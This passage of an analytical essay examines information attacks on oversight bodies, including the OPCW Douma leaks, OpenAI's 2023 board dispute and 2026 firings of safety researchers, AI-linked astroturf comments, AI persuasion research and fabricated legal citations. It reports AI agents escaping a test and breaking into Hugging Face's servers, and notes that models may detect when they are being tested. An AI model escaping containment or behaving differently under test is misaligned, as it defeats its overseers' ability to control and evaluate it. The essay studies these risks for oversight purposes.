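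The OPCW's reason for leaving out that assessment is less convincing. According to SABC News, Arias said it fell outside the mission's remit because it pointed towards who was responsible. But whether the cylinders fell from the sky or somebody carried them in also bears on whether there was an attack at all, which the mission did have to determine.

#### What later investigation found

A separate OPCW team with authority to assign blame spent two years on the case. Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, reported that the team had found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them killed 43 people. The team had reviewed over 19,000 files and statements from 66 witnesses, and it treated staging as one of the scenarios to test.

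Its work answers much of what the inspectors had argued. It concentrated on chlorinated compounds that do not occur naturally, which avoids Whelan's point about background levels. It found identical chemical traces in wood at the two sites. Across 70 samples, it also found a pattern that anyone staging the scene would have had great difficulty producing without knowing where inspectors would later take samples. Its munitions and ballistics specialists concluded that the damage was inconsistent with the cylinders having been placed by hand.

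The toxicology is the weakest part of the answer. The team asked a new toxicologist to assess accounts and data from 55 people, and concluded that the symptoms were consistent with chlorine. Two independent models of how the gas would have spread supported the witnesses' descriptions of how quickly people fell ill. Maté objects that the toxicologist relied on witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos or the earlier German opinion. If so, the OPCW has outweighed that opinion with other evidence without fully explaining it. Still, anyone who claims the attack was staged has to explain the chemical evidence in two buildings as well as the foaming, and the evidence as a whole strongly favours a chlorine attack.

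The team belonged to the organisation whose conclusion was in dispute, which limited its independence. But it brought in a chemist and a toxicologist who had not worked on the earlier report, and it asked Syria and Russia for evidence. Syria didn't reply, and Russia disputed the team's authority and sent nothing.

The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies, reviewed how the OPCW had treated Whelan. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, it set aside the sanctions against him because the OPCW had not properly told him what he was accused of, and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Almassian, one of Whelan's supporters, acknowledges that the tribunal did not rule on the Douma evidence, though supporters hailed the decision as proof that Whelan had been right about Douma. As Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical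 attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) points out, the case was about disciplinary procedure. The OPCW also told the tribunal that the toxicologists' information was not in the published report, which confirms Whelan's complaint about the omission but does not show that the report's conclusion was wrong.

#### How governments used the documents

In January 2020 Russia held an informal meeting of UN Security Council members about the Douma report, where Henderson spoke by video. Before then, Russia appeared to have organised only four such meetings since 1992, the last in 1998, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Syria Chemical Weapons* (2020). The United States called the January meeting a blatant attempt to weaken the OPCW's credibility, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. An account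 of the meeting, including Henderson's doubts, then circulated as an official document of the United Nations (2020). At a later Security Council meeting, Syria's delegate said that OPCW specialists had refuted the organisation's own report.

Russia may have seen Henderson's assessment before the public did. Al-Bab notes that in April 2019, about two weeks before the leak, Russia sent the OPCW a letter whose points about the cylinders closely resembled his. The resemblance is suggestive, but Russian engineers could have reached similar conclusions independently from the same photographs.

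Despite the leaks, the OPCW kept investigating and blamed Syria in 2023. Its member states had already split over Syria, so the documents gave one side better arguments but did not cause the split. The damage was clearer among the staff. An inspector with nearly 17 years' service was barred from working there again, and officials who wanted to pass on one of his scientific objections learned that they should not talk to him.

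### When a warning and an attack are the same document

Henderson told the UN meeting that for him this was not a political debate, and he may well have meant it. An inspector can write down an honest disagreement without attacking anyone, but a government that presents the same paper without the evidence on the other side, in order to discredit the inspectors' employer, is carrying out an information attack by selective framing. Checking the document's authenticity can't distinguish honest disagreement from an attack, because the document is genuine in both cases.

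Russia had a strong interest in promoting any expert who doubted the Douma report, whether or not the expert was right. Its enthusiasm for Henderson's assessment was therefore no reason to believe or dismiss it, but it was a good reason to ask what else was in the file.

In an earlier leak, in April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The laboratory had detected BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and Lavrov suggested that this was the real poison. Al-Bab recounts that the finding was true but had nothing to do with the Skripals, because the BZ came from a control sample used to check laboratories' work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said so within days. Since it could explain the result, publishing the explanation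 did more good than secrecy could have done.

It could not do this so easily with Douma. Its confidentiality rules protected witnesses and shielded its experts from outside pressure, which are serious reasons for secrecy in a war. But it could perhaps have reported that it had consulted toxicologists, what they thought, and why it gave more weight to other evidence, without naming them. A leaker would then have had much less to reveal. Instead, the omission itself drew public attention, and people were still arguing over it in 2026.

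Silencing dissenters does harm even when most of them are wrong. Suppose an oversight body's staff raise ten serious objections in a year, one of which is correct. A strict rule against discussing objections would keep nine weak arguments from hostile governments or competitors, but it would also suppress the one that could have prevented a bad decision. Staff who saw what happened to the first few objectors might never write down the correct objection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has led to a similar argument over whether they had breached the company's trust or done their job.

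If an inspector gave protected files to outsiders, the OPCW's leaders had grounds to discipline him. They did not need to settle that before answering his scientific argument, and an answer in early 2019 would have been useful whether he was a loyal colleague, a leaker or both.

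## Two disputes at OpenAI, in 2023 and 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. In October 2026 the company fired three of its safety researchers. Nobody has shown that an information attack caused either event, but both are useful cases because the people involved have described in unusual detail how evidence reaches an AI developer's directors and safety staff.

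Most of the detail about 2023 comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. The witnesses testified under oath, but about two years or more after the events and in answer to lawyers trying to win the case.

### The memo about Altman

OpenAI's board at the time consisted of Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors who did not work for the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority of the six was four, so Sutskever and the three independent directors could remove Altman only if they all agreed.

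In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). One or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for screenshots.

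Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as did several of its claims. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed her and had not checked those claims with the people they concerned.

One claim was about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Sutskever heard it from Murati, and the memo listed her source as Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, later denied that the firm had fired Altman and said it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Sutskever also passed on a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, and it had not occurred to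 him to ask Brockman about it.

The memo also made the more serious claim that Altman had misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, who has served as the company's general counsel, thought a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. When a lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the review, Sutskever said he didn't know.

The claim came up again at the 2026 trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman did these things.

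Sutskever had better grounds for one accusation. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. If so, that was equivocation, and Sutskever had heard one of the two accounts directly from Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about Altman's conduct. The memo suggested people the directors could talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed this up.

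By 2025 Sutskever thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and he had come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". Gathering the evidence had taken much longer than making the decision. At the trial he said he had spent about a year on it, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

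### What one source can add

Relying on one person makes a long memo weaker than it looks. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a chief executive habitually deceives the board. She then hears three complaints, each of which is three times as likely if he does. If the complaints come from three people who formed their views separately, they multiply her odds by 27:

0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 87%

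Now suppose all three come from one colleague, who is either right about the chief executive in general or wrong about him in general. The second and third complaints add almost nothing, and the odds rise only threefold:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%

The screenshots were better evidence than hearsay because they recorded what people had written at the time. But Murati seems to have chosen most of them, and a director who sees only selected messages can't tell whether they are representative. Nothing in the testimony suggests that she chose unfairly, and the directors could have checked by asking for the rest of each conversation.

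### What the directors had seen for themselves

The directors relied on more than the memo. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She listed lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. Toner described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause".

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. As a director, she knew firsthand whether the board had been told about ChatGPT and did not have to rely on Murati or Sutskever. The directors therefore had some independent evidence, though it concerned different incidents from those in the memo.

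Murati has described her part as smaller than the memo might suggest. She told staff in March 2024 that she had never approached the board with feedback about Altman. She said she had given feedback when individual directors asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it from her. She also said she had not supported the board's action. Sutskever, however, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts could be true, since Murati could have discussed removing Altman without supporting the dismissal that followed.

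Altman disputed the witnesses who had called him dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court.

The directors also compared what Altman had told them about one another. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman wanted her off the board. In December *The New Yorker* reported that he had raised her removal with other directors individually, and that some of them, after comparing notes, felt he had falsely described them as supporting it. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board. Toner said in the 2024 interview that he had lied to other directors to push her out.

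Sutskever's deposition complicates this a little. He thought Toner's paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at one point supported the idea. If Altman told a colleague then that Sutskever agreed with him, it was true. Without a record of who said what and when, an outsider can't tell private persuasion from a muddled account of people who were changing their minds. But comparing notes exposed the inconsistency, as the voting model predicts, and according to the magazine's account it did so before any vote on Toner.

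### Why the board reversed its decision

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire both men and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

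Lack of support explains the reversal better than weak evidence does. The employees and investors had not seen the memo, so they can't have found it unconvincing. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, also signed the letter. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and at the trial he still said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

He said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever said he himself had not been worried about losing his equity. (It was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters, which gave him an interest in the company's success while he testified about its chief executive.)

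Better evidence might still have helped the board keep some support. Bloomberg reported that week that Emmett Shear, who had replaced Murati as interim chief executive, would not stay unless the board could document its reasons. The directors would have struggled to show him or the staff a memo that mostly exposed one colleague's private messages. By then Murati had also signed the employees' letter, so the board had lost the support of its main source as well as the memo's author. Lightcap, Kwon and McGrew signed too. Talking to these three before the vote might not have confirmed the accusations, but it could have warned the directors that the senior staff would not support them.

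That weekend, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever, who opposed it, testified that the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles. He said the proposal came the day after the dismissal, so it is not evidence that a competitor caused the crisis.

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns.

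That criticism of the process agrees with Sutskever's own. The rest of the review's findings are harder to judge, because OpenAI published only a summary and the directors who commissioned the review oversaw a company that Altman was running again. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

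### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. In early October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

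OpenAI said it fired the three because it had concluded, after a thorough investigation, that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

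The researchers replied in a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company, including its Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's latest model to a technology news site. Korbak had to deal with METR while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

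Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the inbox because she was helping with recruitment, and that IT did not end her access when she asked it to after she no longer needed it. The inbox was mixed with her own, she said, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally clicking on a sensitive message.

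Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found disappearing messages switched on in their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. That setting is a reason to ask questions, but many people use it for privacy, and it also deletes the messages that could best clear an innocent person.

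The letter is mainly concerned with the employees who remain. If behaviour that was normal in September could end a career in October, staff may stop raising concerns or talking to outside experts, even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who are unsure what is allowed will probably avoid some permitted behaviour too.

### What an outsider can check

| Disputed point | Accounts so far | Record that might settle it |
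|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI says yes. The researchers say it was still writing those for the investigation. | Dated copies of the policies |
| Did Korbak tell METR too much? | He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. | Messages held by OpenAI and METR |
| Did Jasmine Wang open the email by accident? | She says yes, and that she reported it at once. | Access logs and her requests to IT |
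| Did the three share a board-level memo? | Rumours say so. They say OpenAI never raised it with them. | The memo's distribution list and access logs |
| What did the disappearing messages contain? | The researchers say they shared nothing confidential with outsiders. | Perhaps nothing, if no copy survives |

OpenAI holds nearly all of these records. METR is the nearest thing to an independent source because it could check its own messages with Korbak, but those cover only one of the five points. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the rest, since employers seldom release disciplinary files and some of the material might help an attacker. It could still publish the rules that the researchers broke, with the dates they took effect, without revealing anything about the incident or the researchers.

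Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The letter can't compel an answer. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had left out warnings from two employees. Months before the Hugging Face breach, the two had reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Congress learned of the warnings from *The New York Times* rather than from OpenAI, although the omission may have been an oversight.

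Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's published report on Hugging Face is a partial exception, though METR could write it only because OpenAI had given it access.

It is even harder to check whether the dismissals have silenced people, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so in public. OpenAI could count how many concerns its staff raised before and after October, but a fall might also mean they had less to worry about. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was one of the four organisations that began assessing OpenAI's models from inside in November. Their other fear, that outside assessors would get narrower access than Altman had promised, looks better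 founded.

### Keeping an inquiry secret without skipping the checks

The directors in 2023 had good reason for secrecy. Altman ran the company whose staff and records they would have needed to consult, and he sat on the board himself. Toner has said they told almost nobody in advance because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Losing a single vote would also have left Altman in charge.

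Checking the memo would have increased the risk of a leak. If the directors had interviewed five people, and each had a 10% chance of telling Altman, the chance that he found out would have been 41%:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

But some checks carry less risk than others. Minutes or emails should have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review, and a director can ask for safety records without explaining why. One conversation with Kwon would have tested the most serious second-hand claim in the memo at a 10% risk. The board could have put off the claims about old jobs or left them out.

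Disappearing email was a poor way to keep Altman from suppressing the matter. It makes a leak less likely, but it also makes evidence easier to lose, which is what Sutskever wanted to avoid. An outside lawyer holding a complete copy would have protected the memo from both suppression by Altman and accidental loss.

Once the evidence was safe, the directors could have shown Altman the main accusations a day or two before the vote. He might have corrected the claim about Y Combinator in a few minutes, and his answer about Kwon would have given them something specific to check. He might also have used the time to win over Sutskever, a serious risk because the board would then have kept a chief executive whom three of its members did not trust. But Sutskever changed sides anyway within three days of the dismissal, and by then the board had lost the support of its staff, its investors and its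 main source.

OpenAI had less to fear from the researchers in 2026. It may have needed to examine their phones without warning, in case they deleted messages, but after that they had no vote to influence and no control over the company's records. If the rumour about the board-level memo played any part in the decision, OpenAI could have asked the researchers about it before taking their badges.

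## What AI adds to the threat and to the defence

The attacks described so far took a lot of human work. The FBI had to imitate William Albertson's handwriting, and the GAO's investigators withdrew two applications because they could not produce the technical documents the review boards wanted. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a plausible letter or technical report in seconds. Some oversight bodies have also begun to rely on language models to prepare papers or, when they oversee an AI developer, to provide evidence about the AI itself.

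### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee for each gas appliance they sold, and a higher fee if they missed rising targets for electric models. The agency's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules and rejected them seven to five.

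A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Items on the board's agenda usually attract five comments or fewer. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, later said the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

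Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The agency contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three of the five people who replied said they had not authorised their letters. The other 167 never answered, so the number of unauthorised letters among the 172 could be anything from 3 to 170. People who had never written may have been more likely to reply to a puzzling inquiry, or less likely because they took it for spam. The agency reasonably said it could draw no firm conclusion about the whole batch.

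It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency did not conclude that the comments were AI-generated either. GovTech's headline therefore overstates the investigation's findings. A consultant with a large mailing list could have run this campaign without a language model. But staff who receive 20,000 copies of one form letter can see that it is a single campaign, and a model can make this harder to spot by wording every letter differently at almost no cost.

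#### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members were worried about the cost to property owners and manufacturers, and about whether the electricity grid could cope. Two of those members, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, put the total cost at $7 billion in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025). They also said they had worked for months to rally the public against the rules, so the emails are very unlikely to have changed their minds.

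One changed vote would have produced a six-six tie, so to decide the outcome, the emails probably had to sway at least two of the other five opponents. Those five had also heard from more than 200 speakers at the meeting, and about 40 local governments had opposed the rules. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board passed them. Nguyen and Rodriguez wrote that the board had not voted down a regulation against its staff's advice in more than 25 years. That suggests something unusual happened, but the emails were only one of several unusual things happening at the time.

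The emails would have been weak evidence of public opinion even if every one had been genuine. Clevinger said his company had approached more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. About 4% of them responded, and they made up roughly 0.1% of the region's residents. Nobody knows what the other 99.9% thought, so the board was looking at a selected sample, like the policymakers in the tobacco model. An opinion poll of 1,000 people chosen at random would have been better evidence. The board could still judge the arguments in the letters on their merits, because a good point about rewiring costs is equally good whether the board receives it once or 20,000 times.

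#### A second campaign and a new law

A smaller campaign targeted air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area, who were considering when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters asking for more economic analysis first, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rule, though neither would explain what the money was for. Ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had sent nothing, according to Takemura. The agency's staff recommended a one-year delay but, as in Los Angeles, nobody has shown that the letters caused the recommendation.

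In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general to investigate both campaigns, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which supported the Los Angeles rules. The state legislature then passed SB 1159, which became law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the law, a "person" does not include an AI system or automated agent for purposes of public comment. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it creates barriers to participation and does little about fraud, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

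They have a point about the fraud. An agency can ignore a machine's comment only if it knows that a machine wrote it, and the air regulator did not know. If Clevinger is right that his company used no AI, the definition would not have helped. The real offence in that case is sending a comment in someone's name without permission, which a person can do as easily as a program.

Fake crowds worry researchers partly because they can make one operator's message look like widespread agreement among independent people. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that coordinated AI agents will pose as thousands of separate citizens. It also suggests that some attackers may welcome exposure, because people then start to doubt genuine comments too. But the paper notes that Russia's large Twitter operation in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions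 or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts.

### Can a language model talk a director round?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how far a conversation with a language model moves people's opinions. It recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In an average version of the experiment, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

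Tailoring the argument to the individual raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried giving the models people's initial opinions and reasons, and training them on details such as age, gender and party. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

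When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information, against 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, a model told to make things up was no more convincing than the same model arguing from ordinary information. This fits the argument by Weatherall and colleagues that a propagandist with enough real results has little need for fraud.

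An attacker who had read ten years of a director's emails would know far more than these models did, and could perhaps tailor an argument better. The experiments didn't test that. But private persuasion on the seven-member board doesn't depend on such insight. The executive only has to decide which directors read "safe" and which read "danger", and could use the same template for all seven.

#### Models against debaters and canvassers

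A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

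Most of the models' advantage came from writing more. A model's reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. If the same is true in a boardroom, equal limits on pages and speaking time would remove much of a model's advantage.

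Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The models' persuasive effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. This would do little to protect a board that votes the next morning, but it suggests that a body able to reopen its decisions could reconsider them after most of the effect had worn off.

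Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect on donations, although participants rated the AI's advice as more trustworthy and convincing than a person's. The results may differ because their chatbot acted as an adviser, while the fundraising model was instructed to raise money.

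#### Nobody has tried this on a board

These experiments tested members of the public who were deciding alone. None targeted experts in the subject, officials with a decision to make, or groups that would discuss the matter afterwards. The models' advantage over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among people who knew less), but those people weren't necessarily experts.

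The best evidence about real officials concerns a simpler kind of AI. Some American judges receive a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, cites a research trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode it. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out useful information that it lacked. But a risk score comes without arguments, so these results are weak evidence of how officials would respond to a persuasive chatbot.

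*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to settle on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened as the proportion of agents rose. Agreeing on a description is very different from voting on whether a model is dangerous, but the result suggests that a group is more open to this kind of influence once AI agents make up much of it. This matters for safety teams that work alongside many agents.

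Real influence campaigns have had mixed success. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two of them (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. This more successful operation combined forged documents with a believable organisation to vouch for them, as the GAO's investigators did with a mailbox and an assurance number. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, so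 more successful ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Seven directors with the same assistant

Suppose each of the seven directors, reading the evidence alone, would judge correctly 70% of the time whether a model is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them. The chance that at least four of the seven are right is:

35 × 0.7^4 × 0.3^3 + 21 × 0.7^5 × 0.3^2 + 7 × 0.7^6 × 0.3 + 0.7^7 ≈ 0.87

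Suppose instead that all seven directors read the same AI-written summary and vote according to its conclusion. If the summary is right 70% of the time, the board is also right 70% of the time. Four directors who do this are enough to cancel the benefit of having seven, because four votes are a majority.

| Directors who follow the same summary | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
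| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 or more | 70% |

*The summary and each independent director are right 70% of the time.*

A more accurate assistant can hide this problem. If the summary were right 75% of the time, every director who followed it would be more accurate than before, but the board's accuracy would fall from 87% to 75%. The board would gain from following the summary only if it were right more than 87% of the time. Some assistants may be that accurate on some questions, and a board would then do better to follow them. But this would still make an attacker's job easier, since a planted document would have to distort only one summary rather than mislead four directors.

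People defer to such summaries. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. The analysis helped overall, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but all except one of the models also did appreciable harm. Some participants said they changed their answer because they took the AI for an expert. If seven directors deferred for that reason, they would all make the same mistake at the same time.

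Giving each director an assistant from a different company might not restore their independence. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal questions, found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and received differently worded instructions. This agreement is a risk when the models are wrong, because a director who consults a second assistant will take the matching answer as confirmation.

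### The parole board that relied on invented cases

Tasmania's Parole Board made a mistake of this kind with no attacker involved. It supervises Susan Neill-Fraser, whom a jury convicted in 2010 of murdering her partner. She left prison in 2022 still saying she was innocent. In December 2024 the board forbade her to say so to the media, and in May 2025 it extended the ban to social media, podcasts and statements through other people.

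SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) reports that the board relied on a paper by its secretary, which cited nonexistent legal decisions in support of the restriction. The Human Rights Law Centre, which brought the legal challenge on Neill-Fraser's behalf, said an AI system had probably invented them. Her lawyers raised the problem with the court in August 2026, and the board withdrew the ban that month, about 20 months after it first imposed one. In September the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the conditions invalid.

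The invented cases were only part of the problem. The state also conceded that the board had denied Neill-Fraser a fair procedure, and that the conditions were ambiguous and legally unreasonable, so the ban might have failed even with genuine citations. Checking the cases could still have helped earlier, because a member who looked for them and found nothing would have had good reason to ask what else was wrong with the paper.

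Courts have seen many similar errors. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) collected 520 proceedings in ten jurisdictions, from January 2023 to September 2025, in which the official record mentions suspected or confirmed use or misuse of generative AI. Opposing lawyers in court have every reason to look up a citation, but a parole board's internal papers seldom get such hostile scrutiny. The Human Rights Law Centre complained in *Legal challenge filed against Tasmanian Parole Board’s decision to gag free speech*, published when the case began, that parole boards' powers were largely unchecked. It did not yet know about the citations, and perhaps nobody would have found out about them without the lawsuit.

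### AI systems as witnesses about themselves

A board that oversees an AI developer also has to judge systems that produce some of the evidence about their own behaviour. A model may write the report on a task it has just finished, or answer questions about what it would do in a given situation. Its behaviour in safety tests is also evidence, and the model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

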